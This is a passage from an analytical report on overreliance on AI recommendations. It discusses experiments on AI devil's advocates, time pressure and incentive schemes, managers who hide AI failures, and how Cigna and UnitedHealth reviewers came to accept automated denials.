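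More importantly for overreliance, these studies do not measure whether juniors accept a wrong AI recommendation that their boss has endorsed. The AI supported dissent and never recommended an option for the group to accept or reject, and neither task had a correct answer. An experiment could show groups a wrong recommendation, have the boss endorse it in some groups and stay neutral in others, and compare what juniors say in the discussion with their private answers.

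### Devil's advocates that challenge an AI

In their 2024 experiment, Chiang and colleagues gave groups AI recommendations that could be wrong, but no member outranked another. They recruited 350 people, who formed 120 groups of three, some of which later lost a member. Each participant predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, saw a prediction from a model called RiskComp, discussed the case with their group and could then change their answer. The majority's final answer became the group's decision.

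Some groups discussed the cases by themselves. The others had one of four versions of a devil's advocate based on a language model. The versions differed in what they challenged (RiskComp's prediction or the majority's initial view) and in when they took part (posting three short criticisms at the start or contributing throughout the discussion).

Only the advocate that challenged RiskComp throughout the discussion made groups significantly more accurate than groups without an advocate. The improvement was 0.135 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269, p = .047), or at most about seven percentage points. This is weak evidence, since Chiang and colleagues compared four versions of the advocate and the result was only just significant. No version significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong predictions, so the accuracy gain does not show that an advocate reduces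 overreliance.

To make RiskComp less accurate for some defendants, the researchers left Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier crimes out of its training data. Among the cases that groups judged, RiskComp was right on only 37.5% of those involving such defendants, compared with 62.5% of the others. The improvement came mainly from the other cases, although an advocate would have been especially useful for these defendants. The advocate had RiskComp's predictions but no information about its training, so it had no particular basis for objecting more strongly when RiskComp was likely to be wrong.

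When an advocate objects to every recommendation, people can't tell from its objections which ones are wrong. A dissenting model in a panel at least makes its own prediction. The advocate can help only by making people re-examine the evidence, which may explain why it helped little when they had no way to recognise RiskComp's error. At the water company, the advocate's question could give the engineer a chance to mention the smaller pump, but only if she is present and willing to speak.

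Challenging the majority had no significant effect on accuracy. Chiang and colleagues suspect that the advocate's arguments were not persuasive enough, or that they reduced members' confidence and made them less willing to talk. Earlier research suggests that people who sincerely disagree are more convincing than people who pretend to. The advocate ran on GPT-3.5, which is much weaker than the models available in 2026. A current model might argue better, but it would still have no opinion of its own to defend.

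Better decisions can also feel worse to the people who make them. Members of the most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest, and they rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without an advocate. A company that judged the advocate by how much employees liked their meetings might therefore drop the version that helped most. Lee and colleagues' satisfaction scores have the opposite problem, since people can be pleased with a discussion that leads to a bad decision.

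### Helping a group share what it knows

Córdova and colleagues asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a university job. Each member received six facts about each candidate, four that the whole group had and two that nobody else had. The group could identify the best candidate only by combining what its members knew. In two-thirds of the groups, an AI facilitator tried to help members share information. It summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to contribute and played devil's advocate when the group seemed to agree too quickly. It posted either to the whole group or privately to each member. The researchers did not give it the members' information sheets or tell it which candidate was best.

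Without the AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) reached the right decision, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) with it, whether it posted publicly or privately. Groups with a public facilitator also shared more of the facts about the best candidate that only one member knew (2.3 on average, compared with 1.7). The private facilitator did not significantly increase this sharing, and participants liked it less. Because every facilitator could do all three things, the experiment does not show how much playing devil's advocate contributed.

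A group counted as right, and earned a bonus, only if all three members chose the best candidate. The AI made groups much more likely to be unanimous, so part of the improvement may come from persuading the last person who disagreed. This raises the score when the majority is right, but it removes the only sign of a mistake when the majority is wrong.

These groups also had no ranks, so the AI's way of encouraging quiet members may not suit the engineer. A stranger in an online chat may be quiet because she hasn't found a chance to speak, and an invitation solves that. The engineer may be quiet because she is afraid of the directors, and if the AI asks for her opinion in front of them, she has to choose between contradicting them and agreeing with something she knows is wrong.

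### Managers who hide AI failures

Employees may also hide their doubts when executives expect an AI tool to succeed. Diana Enriquez, a sociologist by training, interviewed 50 middle managers over eight months from spring 2025. *In Weak Job Market, Middle Managers Increasingly Forced to Feign AI Success* (Enriquez, 2026) reports that managers often go along with requests to automate work even when the tool adds little. Some pretend that an AI wrote a draft without errors when it had failed to produce anything coherent. With few other jobs available, they are reluctant to complain, and they feel pressure to seem enthusiastic about AI.

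These managers noticed the bad draft and replaced it, so they did not overrely on AI themselves. But their silence can cause overreliance elsewhere. Suppose a tool writes 100 reports, 30 of them unusable, and managers rewrite those 30 and give the tool the credit. Executives then see 100 good reports. They may reasonably decide to skip checks on the next batch, or to introduce the tool in a department whose staff can't recognise its mistakes.

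Middle managers also decide which of their employees' concerns to pass on. If concerns have to go through three levels of management, and the managers at each level pass on 70% of those they hear, executives will hear about a third of the concerns that employees raise. They may conclude that employees have few problems with the tool, even if nobody has lied to them.

The interviews can show that some managers hide AI failures, but not how common this is. Enriquez does not explain how she chose the managers or how many of them had faked a success. People who are unhappy with AI at work may be more willing to talk about it. The interviews cannot establish that pressure from executives caused the silence, because they do not compare these managers with similar ones whose executives welcome bad news. They also do not measure whether executives later accepted more wrong recommendations.

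Executives would not see the problem in usage data either. Enriquez notes that senior leaders can track how actively their teams use AI, but a manager who opens the tool, discards its draft and writes the report herself still counts as an active user. To find out how well the tool works, executives would have to compare its original drafts with the reports managers sent. They would also have to convince managers that they won't lose their jobs for answering honestly.

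## Judging AI advice under time pressure

The water company's analyst has forty estimates to file by Friday. Even if nobody would mind her overriding the AI tool, she may not have time to work out when she should. The deadline could make her accept more of the tool's wrong figures, or ignore the tool and file her own quick guess. Laboratory experiments have found signs of both effects.

### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

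Rosbach and colleagues also tested time pressure in their experiment, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first without AI and then with it. In both rounds, they put a 10-second countdown on half of the images. The AI was a working image-recognition model that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

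Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias by counting the crossings to the wrong side of the 25% threshold described earlier, although this count is closer to a measure of overreliance. To measure anchoring, they used a regression to calculate how much weight experts gave to the AI's prediction and to their own first estimate when making their second.

| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
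| Gave up a correct answer after a wrong prediction | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Weight on the AI's prediction | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Weight on the expert's own first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |

The countdown did not detectably change how often experts gave up a correct answer. But with so few cases, the experiment could easily have missed a rise or fall of three or four percentage points, about half of the 7% rate.

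Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made these errors more severe, but they did not test the difference statistically. The difference was 8.4 points, and a 95% confidence interval calculated from the published averages and standard deviations runs from roughly −4 to 21, so the difference could be due to chance.

The evidence for stronger anchoring is better. In a separate comparison, experts moved an average of 0.48 of the way towards the AI's prediction without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = .017). But this may have been sensible, because their unaided estimates were somewhat worse under the countdown. If 0.50 was the right weight to give the AI without the countdown, the formula given earlier for independent, unbiased errors puts the right weight with it at about 0.56, which is about the same increase as the experts made.

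Experts' estimates might also change over the two weeks between rounds without any help, for example from 27% to 22%, and no group made a second estimate without the AI. Some of the 38 harmful changes would therefore probably have happened anyway, as would some of the 29 cases in which an expert moved to the correct side after a correct prediction.

More experienced experts relied less on the AI, which protects them from its errors but makes them less accurate when it is right. Rosbach and colleagues also note that pathologists' time pressure normally comes from the number of specimens waiting, not from a countdown on each one. A pathologist with a full tray can hurry through the easy specimens and spend longer on a difficult one, but the experiment did not allow this.

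### More time to disagree

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether extra time weakens anchoring on an AI's prediction. They asked 47 crowd-workers to predict whether students would pass a class, using facts such as absences and past failures. The AI's prediction was on the screen from the start. Workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student and could not move on early.

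The experimenters reversed a correct prediction for eight of the 36 students. Workers rejected 48% of these reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The fitted trend was an increase of about one percentage point per additional second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8.

Extra time did not have the same effect on the AI's own mistakes. The published accuracy figures imply that the AI was wrong about seven of the other 28 students. Workers disagreed with only about 10% of these 28 predictions, however long they had. Even if every disagreement was justified, they rejected at most about 40% of the AI's own errors. (Collins finds the 10% so low that he suspects a mistake in the chart.)

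The reversed predictions were probably easier to catch than the AI's own mistakes would be. The AI's original predictions for these students were correct, so the facts on the screen supported the correct answer, and a worker with enough time could see that the reversed prediction didn't fit. When the AI itself is wrong, the facts that led it to the wrong answer may mislead the worker too.

Rastogi and colleagues define anchoring with a version of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on new evidence. The odds a person gives to an answer are

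(evidence)^α × (AI's prediction)^β × (prior belief)^γ

where each term is a ratio showing how strongly that source favours the answer. A rational person has exponents of 1, and an anchored person has a β above 1. For someone who believes the AI is 85% accurate, its prediction should multiply the odds by 5.7 (0.85 / 0.15). With a β of 2, it multiplies them by 32.

The experiment measured how often workers agreed with the AI but did not estimate β. The 85% claim that Collins criticises also gave workers good reason to agree. The results therefore show that time made workers more willing to reject some wrong predictions, but not that they had previously given the AI too much weight.

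In a second experiment on dividing limited time, Rastogi and colleagues gave some workers 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. Workers who were also shown the confidence level were better at rejecting wrong low-confidence predictions. Overall accuracy was about the same as when every case got 18 seconds.

The analyst could divide her time in the same way. If she has 20 hours for forty estimates, she can spend half an hour on each. If the tool is unsure about ten of them, she can instead spend 90 minutes on each of those ten and 10 minutes on each of the rest. This helps only if the tool is wrong more often when it is unsure, and if she would find something it missed by spending an extra hour on a pump.

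### Timers, penalties and explanations

The effect of time pressure can also depend on when people see the AI's answer. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to the aliens' symptoms. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation with the question, some saw it only after giving their own answer, and some got a random mix of these two arrangements and no AI help. When under time pressure, participants saw one timer counting down to the end of the shift and another for the recommended maximum of one minute per alien.

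In the first experiment, with 159 people, the timers switched on and off every five minutes. Among people who saw the recommendation first, overreliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, but the difference was not significant. However, people who had worked with timers kept up their faster pace after the timers disappeared, which made the timers' effect harder to measure. In the second experiment, each of 316 people therefore had timers either throughout or not at all. Pressure significantly increased overreliance among people who saw the recommendation first (p = .008). Under pressure, they were faster and overrelied more than people who answered before seeing the recommendation, but their accuracy was similar.

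Swaroop and colleagues counted people as overrelying on the AI when they followed either a wrong recommendation or an acceptable one that was not the best. The AI gave each kind of recommendation a fifth of the time. Someone in a hurry may reasonably settle for an acceptable medicine, so not all of this overreliance was a mistake.

Working faster also has benefits. In the first experiment, people who saw the recommendation first averaged 48 seconds and a score of 0.74 per alien without timers, compared with 39 seconds and 0.72 with them. At those rates, an hour's work would earn about 56 of 75 possible points without timers and 66 of 92 with them, but the points lost to errors would rise from 19 to 26. In a hospital, the harm from the extra errors could easily outweigh the benefit of getting more work done.

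In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, people who overrelied on the AI more in the first ten minutes also tended to do so in the last ten, with or without timers. Scores on personality questionnaires were only weakly related to overreliance, so a manager would probably learn more from how employees handle known errors than from a personality test.

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) compared a time limit with a financial penalty. They asked 302 crowd-workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Workers answered, saw AI advice that was wrong half the time, and answered again. They earned a $0.50 bonus for each correct answer. In one condition they also lost $0.80 for each wrong answer, and in another they earned the bonus only if they answered within 30 seconds. Some workers saw no explanation of the advice,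 some saw highlighted words, and some saw a short explanation written by ChatGPT.

The penalty made workers spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. People get only about 55% of these reviews right without help, barely better than guessing, so thinking for longer may not have helped them much.

The time limit made workers less accurate, although on average they used only about 20 of their 30 seconds. When the advice came with explanations, workers under the time limit were less likely to use correct advice to fix a mistake and less likely to keep a right answer when the advice was wrong. Both declines were significant only with ChatGPT's explanations. Haduong and Smith say that workers in a hurry relied more on the AI, and some workers said the same. But if workers had simply followed the AI more, they would have corrected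 more of their mistakes, and they corrected fewer.

### Why hurry can also reduce reliance

Earlier studies differ on whether time pressure makes people rely more or less on automation. Rice and colleagues found that people relied on it more, while Rieger and Manzey found that they relied on it less (both as cited by Rosbach and colleagues). Cao and colleagues found that the direction depended on the task and on when the pressure began (as cited by Swaroop and colleagues).

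One likely reason is that using an AI also takes time. A person in a hurry may choose whichever answer takes the least further effort, and which answer that is depends on how the work is set up. If the analyst's form opens with the tool's £150,000 already filled in, it is quickest to leave it there. If she has to type in the pump's specifications and wait for a result, it is quicker to skip the tool and guess. If she has already written down £100,000 when the tool's figure appears, it is quickest to keep her own. The first arrangement encourages overreliance, and the other two encourage underreliance.

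This fits the alien experiment, where people who saw the AI's recommendation first overrelied on it more under pressure. It doesn't fully explain the hotel-review results, because those workers had already answered and still gave up more right answers under the time limit. Hurry may have made them worse at telling good advice from bad, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss. Some workers may also have followed the advice without reading the explanation, while others ignored the advice.

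An analyst's acceptance rate would not show that a deadline had made her worse at telling the AI's right figures from its wrong ones. If the deadline makes her accept five more wrong figures a month and reject five more right ones, her rate stays the same, although she has made ten more mistakes.

### What a check is worth to the reviewer

Whether people use their available time to check AI advice also depends on what they gain from checking. In a hypothetical example, an AI prepares invoices and a reviewer approves them. The AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and a careful check finds 80% of its errors. Each missed error costs the organisation $200 and the reviewer $20, through a smaller bonus. Each check takes $1.50 of paid time, which the example counts as a cost to whoever decides whether to check, because a reviewer with a quota needs that time for other invoices.

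Checking is worthwhile when

e × d × L > c

where e is the AI's error rate, d is the share of errors a check finds, L is the loss from a missed error and c is the cost of the check. The expected gain is 0.05 × 0.8 × $20 = $0.80 for the reviewer and 0.05 × 0.8 × $200 = $8 for the organisation. A reviewer who considers only her own costs skips a check that the organisation should want.

The reviewer would check invoices if the AI were wrong in more than about 9.4% of cases, while the organisation would want checks at any error rate above 0.94%. Between these two rates, the organisation wants checks that she wouldn't make. A more accurate AI can therefore lead to more missed errors. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, she checks every invoice and misses 20 of the 100 errors in 1,000 invoices. If an upgrade halves the error rate to 5%, she stops checking and misses all 50.

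Sometimes the organisation is better off without a check. If a deadline is so tight that one check costs more than $8 in delayed work, skipping it is right for both of them. The same is true if checks seldom find errors, since a check that found only 10% of them would be worth $1 to the organisation, less than it costs. When checks find so little, as perhaps with the hotel reviews, a penalty for errors only slows people down.

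When checks do work, the organisation could make them worthwhile for the reviewer in several ways.

- It could raise her loss from a missed error above $37.50, but she might then reject correct invoices to be safe.
- It could pay her more than $17.50 for each real error she finds. Paying for each completed check would be simpler, but she could tick the box without looking.
- It could plant known errors in another 5% of invoices and make her lose the same $20 for missing one. A check would then be worth $1.60 to her, just enough to cover its cost.

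### Paying people to solve cases themselves

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, make a similar argument about when people accept an AI's answer. In their model, a person can accept the answer or solve the case herself, which takes effort. She accepts if

P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ / (γ + β)

P(AI) is the chance that the AI is right, P(H) is the chance that the person is right, λ is the cost of her effort, γ is her reward for a right answer and β is her penalty for a wrong one. If she earns 6p for a right answer, loses nothing for a wrong one and puts the cost of her effort at 1.2p, she accepts the AI's answer even if it is up to 20 percentage points less likely to be right than her own.

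Holstein and colleagues call this a misalignment of incentives, but saving effort is not always a mistake. If an employee's time is worth more than the small gain in accuracy, her employer should also want her to accept the AI's answer. Incentives are misaligned when she has less at stake than the organisation. In the invoice example, her stake is a tenth of the organisation's, so she tolerates a gap in accuracy ten times as large as the organisation would.

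The proposed solution is to pay people a bonus, θ, for each case they solve correctly themselves. A bonus of λ / P(H) exactly makes up for the effort. If the person in the example is right 60% of the time, that bonus is 2p. With a larger bonus, she will solve some cases herself even though the AI is more likely to be right.

Holstein and colleagues tested two bonus schemes with 180 online participants, 60 on each scheme and 60 on ordinary pay. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose whether to accept the answer or solve the image themselves. Those who chose to solve it moved to a screen that showed 16 categories but no longer showed the AI's answer. The static scheme paid the same bonus on every image, and the dynamic scheme paid a larger one only when the AI's confidence was low. Participants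 could earn at most £1.80 under each scheme.

| | Ordinary pay | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for accepting a right answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Pay for solving correctly, AI confident | 6p | 6p | 3p |
| Pay for solving correctly, AI unsure | 6p | 6p | 9p |
| Accepted the AI's answer, all images | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accepted it where people do better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
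| Accepted it where the AI does better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Chose to solve but gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Final answers correct | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The percentages are weighted averages, so the overall acceptance rates may fall outside the range of the rates for particular kinds of image. Both schemes reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer where people do better than the AI, which is the closest measure of overreliance. But they also reduced how often people accepted it where it was the better choice.

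The static scheme backfired because it paid people for choosing to solve an image, whether or not they thought about it. A participant who agreed with the AI could open the next screen, select the same answer and earn 6p instead of 3p. Some participants said they did this. Answers matching the AI's were much more common than with ordinary pay, although not all of them were copies, since two correct answers are always the same.

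The static bonus was also probably too large. Holstein and colleagues made it as large as the basic reward because they assumed that solving an image would take 20 seconds, so someone who solved every image would finish only half of them. Participants in the static scheme chose to solve most images and still averaged about 11 seconds per image. By the same calculation, a bonus of about a ninth of the basic reward would have been enough. However, copying the AI's answer is quick, so the images they did solve may have taken longer than 11 seconds each.

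The effects on accuracy are much less certain than those on reliance. Holstein and colleagues report that the dynamic scheme significantly improved accuracy and the static one significantly reduced it, but both differences are only about a tenth of a standard deviation. They also seem to have counted the statistical weights as extra participants in their tests. With 60 people in each group, an ordinary test would give a p-value of about .6 for the overall gain from the dynamic scheme. On images where people do better, the dynamic scheme raised accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3%, but the p-value for that gain would still be about .17.

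People in the dynamic scheme also worked more slowly and reported more mental effort. They gave about 15 correct answers in five minutes (images completed multiplied by accuracy), compared with 16 for ordinary pay and 17 for the static scheme. The dynamic scheme may still suit an organisation that can let unfinished cases wait until the next day, but it could leave more cases without a correct answer if all of them must be done by a fixed deadline.

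The water company could show the analyst which of the tool's estimates are uncertain, so that she knows where to spend her time, but hide the figures until she has recorded her own, so that she can't copy them. It could then pay her a bonus if the figure she recorded turned out to be close to the final bill.

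## Health insurers' reviewers and production targets

American health insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary, but many states require a doctor to review the case first. At two of the largest insurers, Cigna and UnitedHealth, software assessed cases before the doctor did. Managers tracked how fast staff worked, or how closely they followed the software's prediction. Most of the public information about this comes from leaked documents, former employees and lawsuits, and both companies dispute important parts of it.

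### Cigna's bulk denials

Cigna's PxDx process (short for "procedure to diagnosis") handles bills for about 50 cheap tests and treatments, such as vitamin D tests. For each one, Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses that justify it. The doctor's bill has one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. If the codes match the list, Cigna pays automatically. Otherwise, the software sends the claim to a medical director, a doctor who reviews claims for the company.

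ProPublica reported in a 2023 investigation with The Capitol Forum that medical directors signed these denials electronically in batches, without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Patients then received a letter, signed by a doctor, saying that the treatment was not medically necessary.

Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims, which would take about 40 hours at that speed. Every month, medical directors received a scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

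One of the denied claims was for a $350 blood test that confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although finding a deficiency requires a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx is "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm" but software that matches codes. It said the review happens after treatment, so it does not stop anyone from getting care, and that most patients pay nothing extra after a denial. Cigna adds on a page about the process that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, that doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code, and that medical directors have no incentive to deny. *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, from the trade publication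 Becker's, reports the company's statement that a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time.

The limit of 50 is consistent with the former doctor's account of clearing 50 claims in ten seconds. The 94% is the share of claims with matching codes, so it does not show whether the doctors were right to deny the rest. The number of mismatched claims that medical directors decided to pay would be more useful. If they paid almost none, either Cigna's list was nearly perfect or the doctors were not catching its errors.

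Matching codes against a list is an algorithm, though few people would call it AI. An expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* says very simple rules cause much of the harm from automated denials. A doctor who signs 50 denials without reading them would also miss a sophisticated AI's mistakes. But the doctors using PxDx apparently never compared its output with a patient's records, so PxDx is not evidence that doctors find AI persuasive.

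### Speed targets without software

Cigna's doctors also worked under speed targets when the recommendation came from a person. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, describe medical directors who reviewed cases that nurses had flagged for denial. A monthly dashboard, which Cigna shared with more than 70 doctors, allotted a time to each type of case. A request to approve treatment in advance had four minutes. The reporters found a formula that reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors exactly:

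score = (cases × minutes allotted per case) / minutes worked

Cigna said the formula might be inaccurate but did not explain how.

Debby Day, a medical director for nearly 15 years, checked the nurses' work and found serious mistakes. In one case, a nurse had recommended refusing an ultrasound of the neck, when the patient had injured a hip and needed the scan. In 2020, Cigna told Day to raise her score to at least 70% or risk losing her job.

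If she handled only requests with a four-minute allotment, a score of 70% would give her an average of 5.7 minutes per request. If a careful review takes ten minutes and pasting in the denial the nurse has already written takes two, she could then review only 46% of her cases carefully. Former medical directors said pasting in the nurse's denial was common enough to have a name, "click and close".

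Cigna disputes this account, saying that its doctors may not rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation, that denials take longer than approvals, and that pay does not depend on how quickly doctors handle cases. But Day's manager told her in a 2019 email that the volume of cases was one factor in raises and bonuses. Another former medical director agreed with Day that denying was quicker, because the nurse had already supplied the wording. This fits the earlier experiments, in which people under time pressure seemed to choose whichever answer took the least further effort. Doctors can therefore accept wrong denials even if they have no special trust in machines.

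### Keeping patients' stays close to a prediction

UnitedHealth is the largest provider of Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to America's public health insurance for older and disabled people. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages the care of patients who need rehabilitation in a nursing home after leaving hospital. A naviHealth tool called nH Predict compares each patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with records of 6 million earlier patients. It then estimates how much care the patient will need and when they can leave.

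The staff who use the tool have less authority than those who make the final decision. UnitedHealth Group says in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who may approve coverage but not deny it. About 122 medical directors, all physicians, decide whether to deny coverage.

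Ross and Herman (2023), in a series of articles for the health publication STAT, reported that naviHealth gave these coordinators, whom they call case managers, a target based on the predictions. In 2022, case managers had to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted number of days. In 2023, the limit fell to less than 1%. It applied to the combined stays of all of a case manager's patients, so if the tool predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays had to total less than 101 days.

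This left little room for patients who recovered slowly. One case manager had 27 patients. If the tool predicted 17 days for each, the 1% allowance would be less than five extra days across all 27. In a case reported by LeadingAge, a group that represents nursing homes, nH Predict estimated a stay of 13.2 days for a patient who was prescribed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond that. One such patient would need more than three times the allowance for all 27.

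Even if the predictions were right on average, case managers would often miss the target by chance. Suppose the time patients need varies around the prediction with a standard deviation of eight days. A case manager who discharges 48 patients a month, each with a predicted stay of 17 days, would exceed the 1% limit in about 44% of months. To meet the target reliably, she would have to send some patients home too early.

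The calculation also included "short stays", such as those of patients who soon went back to hospital. If naviHealth simply subtracted actual days from predicted days, a patient who returned to hospital after three days of a predicted 17 would have counted as 14 days under the prediction and improved the case manager's figures.

According to Ross and Herman, managers pushed back when employees tried to extend care beyond the predicted date, and asked whether employees who repeatedly did so needed retraining. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing her performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing paperwork late. Because the company had more than one reason, her case does not show whether missing the length-of-stay target alone would lead to dismissal. The patients suing UnitedHealth go further, alleging in their *Amended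 Complaint* (2024) that the company disciplined and dismissed employees for departing from the predictions.

UnitedHealth says that nH Predict helps families and caregivers plan and does not make coverage decisions. Physicians decide on denials using Medicare's criteria. The company told STAT that the 1% target used company-wide data and was one of several performance measures, and that supervisors looked into the reasons for a missed target.

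But the tool could influence decisions without making them, because its prediction became the starting point and anyone who disagreed had to argue against it. Case managers timed their reviews around the predicted date and were told to mention a tentative discharge date on their first visit, so that a denial would not come as a surprise. A training document suggested asking "Why would this patient be any different?" if a nurse at the nursing home objected that the patient was not safe to leave.

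The physicians' review may not have corrected this. In 2021, employees complained that a physician had repeatedly overturned their recommendations to continue care, including in two cases where patients still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The case managers knew the patients but had a target to meet, and the physician who made the final decision may not have read everything they wrote. A naviHealth manager told STAT that the company was unaware of these complaints and that it trains physicians to read every document.

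Some of the shorter stays were probably right. Nursing homes have made money by keeping patients longer than necessary, and most patients would rather be at home, where they are less likely to catch an infection. One former care coordinator supported the tool for this reason. Several former employees told STAT that the algorithm was useful and that the problem was how the company applied it.

### Denial rates and appeals

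A 2024 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota cites this finding in its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026).

The increase cannot be attributed to the tool alone. Post-acute care includes rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict. NaviHealth also had rules that led to denials. Until November 2023, for example, its frontline staff could not approve rehabilitation for most permanent nursing home residents. They had to send these requests to physicians, who usually denied them, according to one current and one former employee. NaviHealth disputes that account and says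 the cases were complex enough to need a physician.

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth claims that when patients appeal against denials based on nH Predict, they win over 90% of the time, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. This does not mean that the tool is wrong 90% of the time, because few patients appeal. At Cigna, an internal document estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Suppose the same share of UnitedHealth's patients appealed. Out of 1,000 denials, 50 patients would appeal and 45 would win. If every other denial was right, 4.5% of the denials were wrong. If every other denial was wrong, the figure is 99.5%. In general, if a is the share of denials that patients appeal and r is the share of appeals they win, the share of wrong denials lies between

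ar and 1 − a(1 − r)

assuming that the appeals themselves reach the right answer.

Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the overall error rate. But some of the patients who most need care may be too ill to appeal. The same patient can also win several times. A former case manager said that when patients won, a supervisor had her request new medical records immediately so that the company could start another review.

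A denial can also be wrong when the tool predicted the patient's recovery correctly, because a physician might misapply Medicare's rules. And if the tool predicts a longer stay than a patient needs, the patient has no reason to appeal. Measuring the tool's error rate would require clinicians who had not seen its predictions to judge how long a random sample of patients needed to stay, including patients whose coverage naviHealth had extended.

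NaviHealth could have used appeals to find its mistakes, but according to Lynch, supervisors counted them against individual case managers. She recalled a supervisor telling her, "Your appeals are high." A case manager can lower the number of appeals by recommending fewer wrong denials or by talking patients out of appealing.

### Why reviewers accepted denials

Reviewers may have accepted wrong denials because they trusted the software, because they feared missing their targets, or because the organisation wanted the denials. Each explanation requires different supporting evidence and a different remedy.

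If reviewers followed the tool because they trusted it, those who first judged a patient without it would change their minds when they saw its prediction. They would also accept predictions that were too generous, and would behave much the same after managers dropped the target. The case managers who spoke to STAT instead doubted the predictions and followed them anyway. But they may not be typical, because people who trusted the tool would have had less reason to contact a reporter.

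If fear was the cause, reviewers' private opinions would differ from what they recorded. Patients' stays would also have moved closer to the predictions when the target narrowed from 3% to 1%, even if the tool stayed the same. This shift would have been largest among case managers who were about to miss the target. The former case managers' accounts support this explanation. These case managers resemble the participants who followed an AI against their own judgment because managers paid them smaller bonuses when they overrode it.

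The design of the targets is some evidence of what the organisation wanted. As STAT describes it, the 1% limit penalised only long stays, whereas a company that wanted stays of the right length would also have asked case managers why patients had gone home too soon. At Cigna, a 2014 presentation estimated that adding a nerve test to the PxDx list would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. Cigna had been paying for all of these tests without looking at the patients' files. Alan Muney, the executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx cases, and that requiring manual reviews would mean hiring many more medical directors.

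An insurer that only wanted to stop paying for useless tests would also forecast savings, so a forecast does not prove that a company wanted wrong denials. Cigna says the savings go to its clients, mostly employers, rather than to its own profits. How managers responded when they learned of errors would be better evidence. If appeals showed that a rule was often wrong and managers kept it because it saved money, they wanted the denials more than accuracy.

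Different explanations can also apply to different people in the same company. Executives may set a target to lower costs, case managers may follow the tool to meet it, and physicians may approve the result because they trust the tool or the case managers. For PxDx, the evidence points mainly to the organisation, since Muney describes denial without individual review as part of the design. For naviHealth, the evidence points to the targets as the reason case managers followed the tool, but it is much less clear why physicians agreed.

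### The lawsuits in 2026

Evidence from the case against UnitedHealth could help answer that question. In March 2026, the Minnesota court ordered the company to hand over documents about how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors involved in post-acute care. The documents must go back to November 2017, before UnitedHealth began using nH Predict, so they could show whether managers changed what they rewarded when the company adopted the tool.

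The remaining claims are about contracts. UnitedHealth said in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and the patients argue that it broke this promise by using AI. The March order did not decide whether nH Predict was used to make these decisions. On 1 September, a judge allowed UnitedHealth to amend its defence and gave the patients until 14 October to name their experts, according to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026). The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) describes the new argument as a filed-rate defence, based on a rule that stops courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator.

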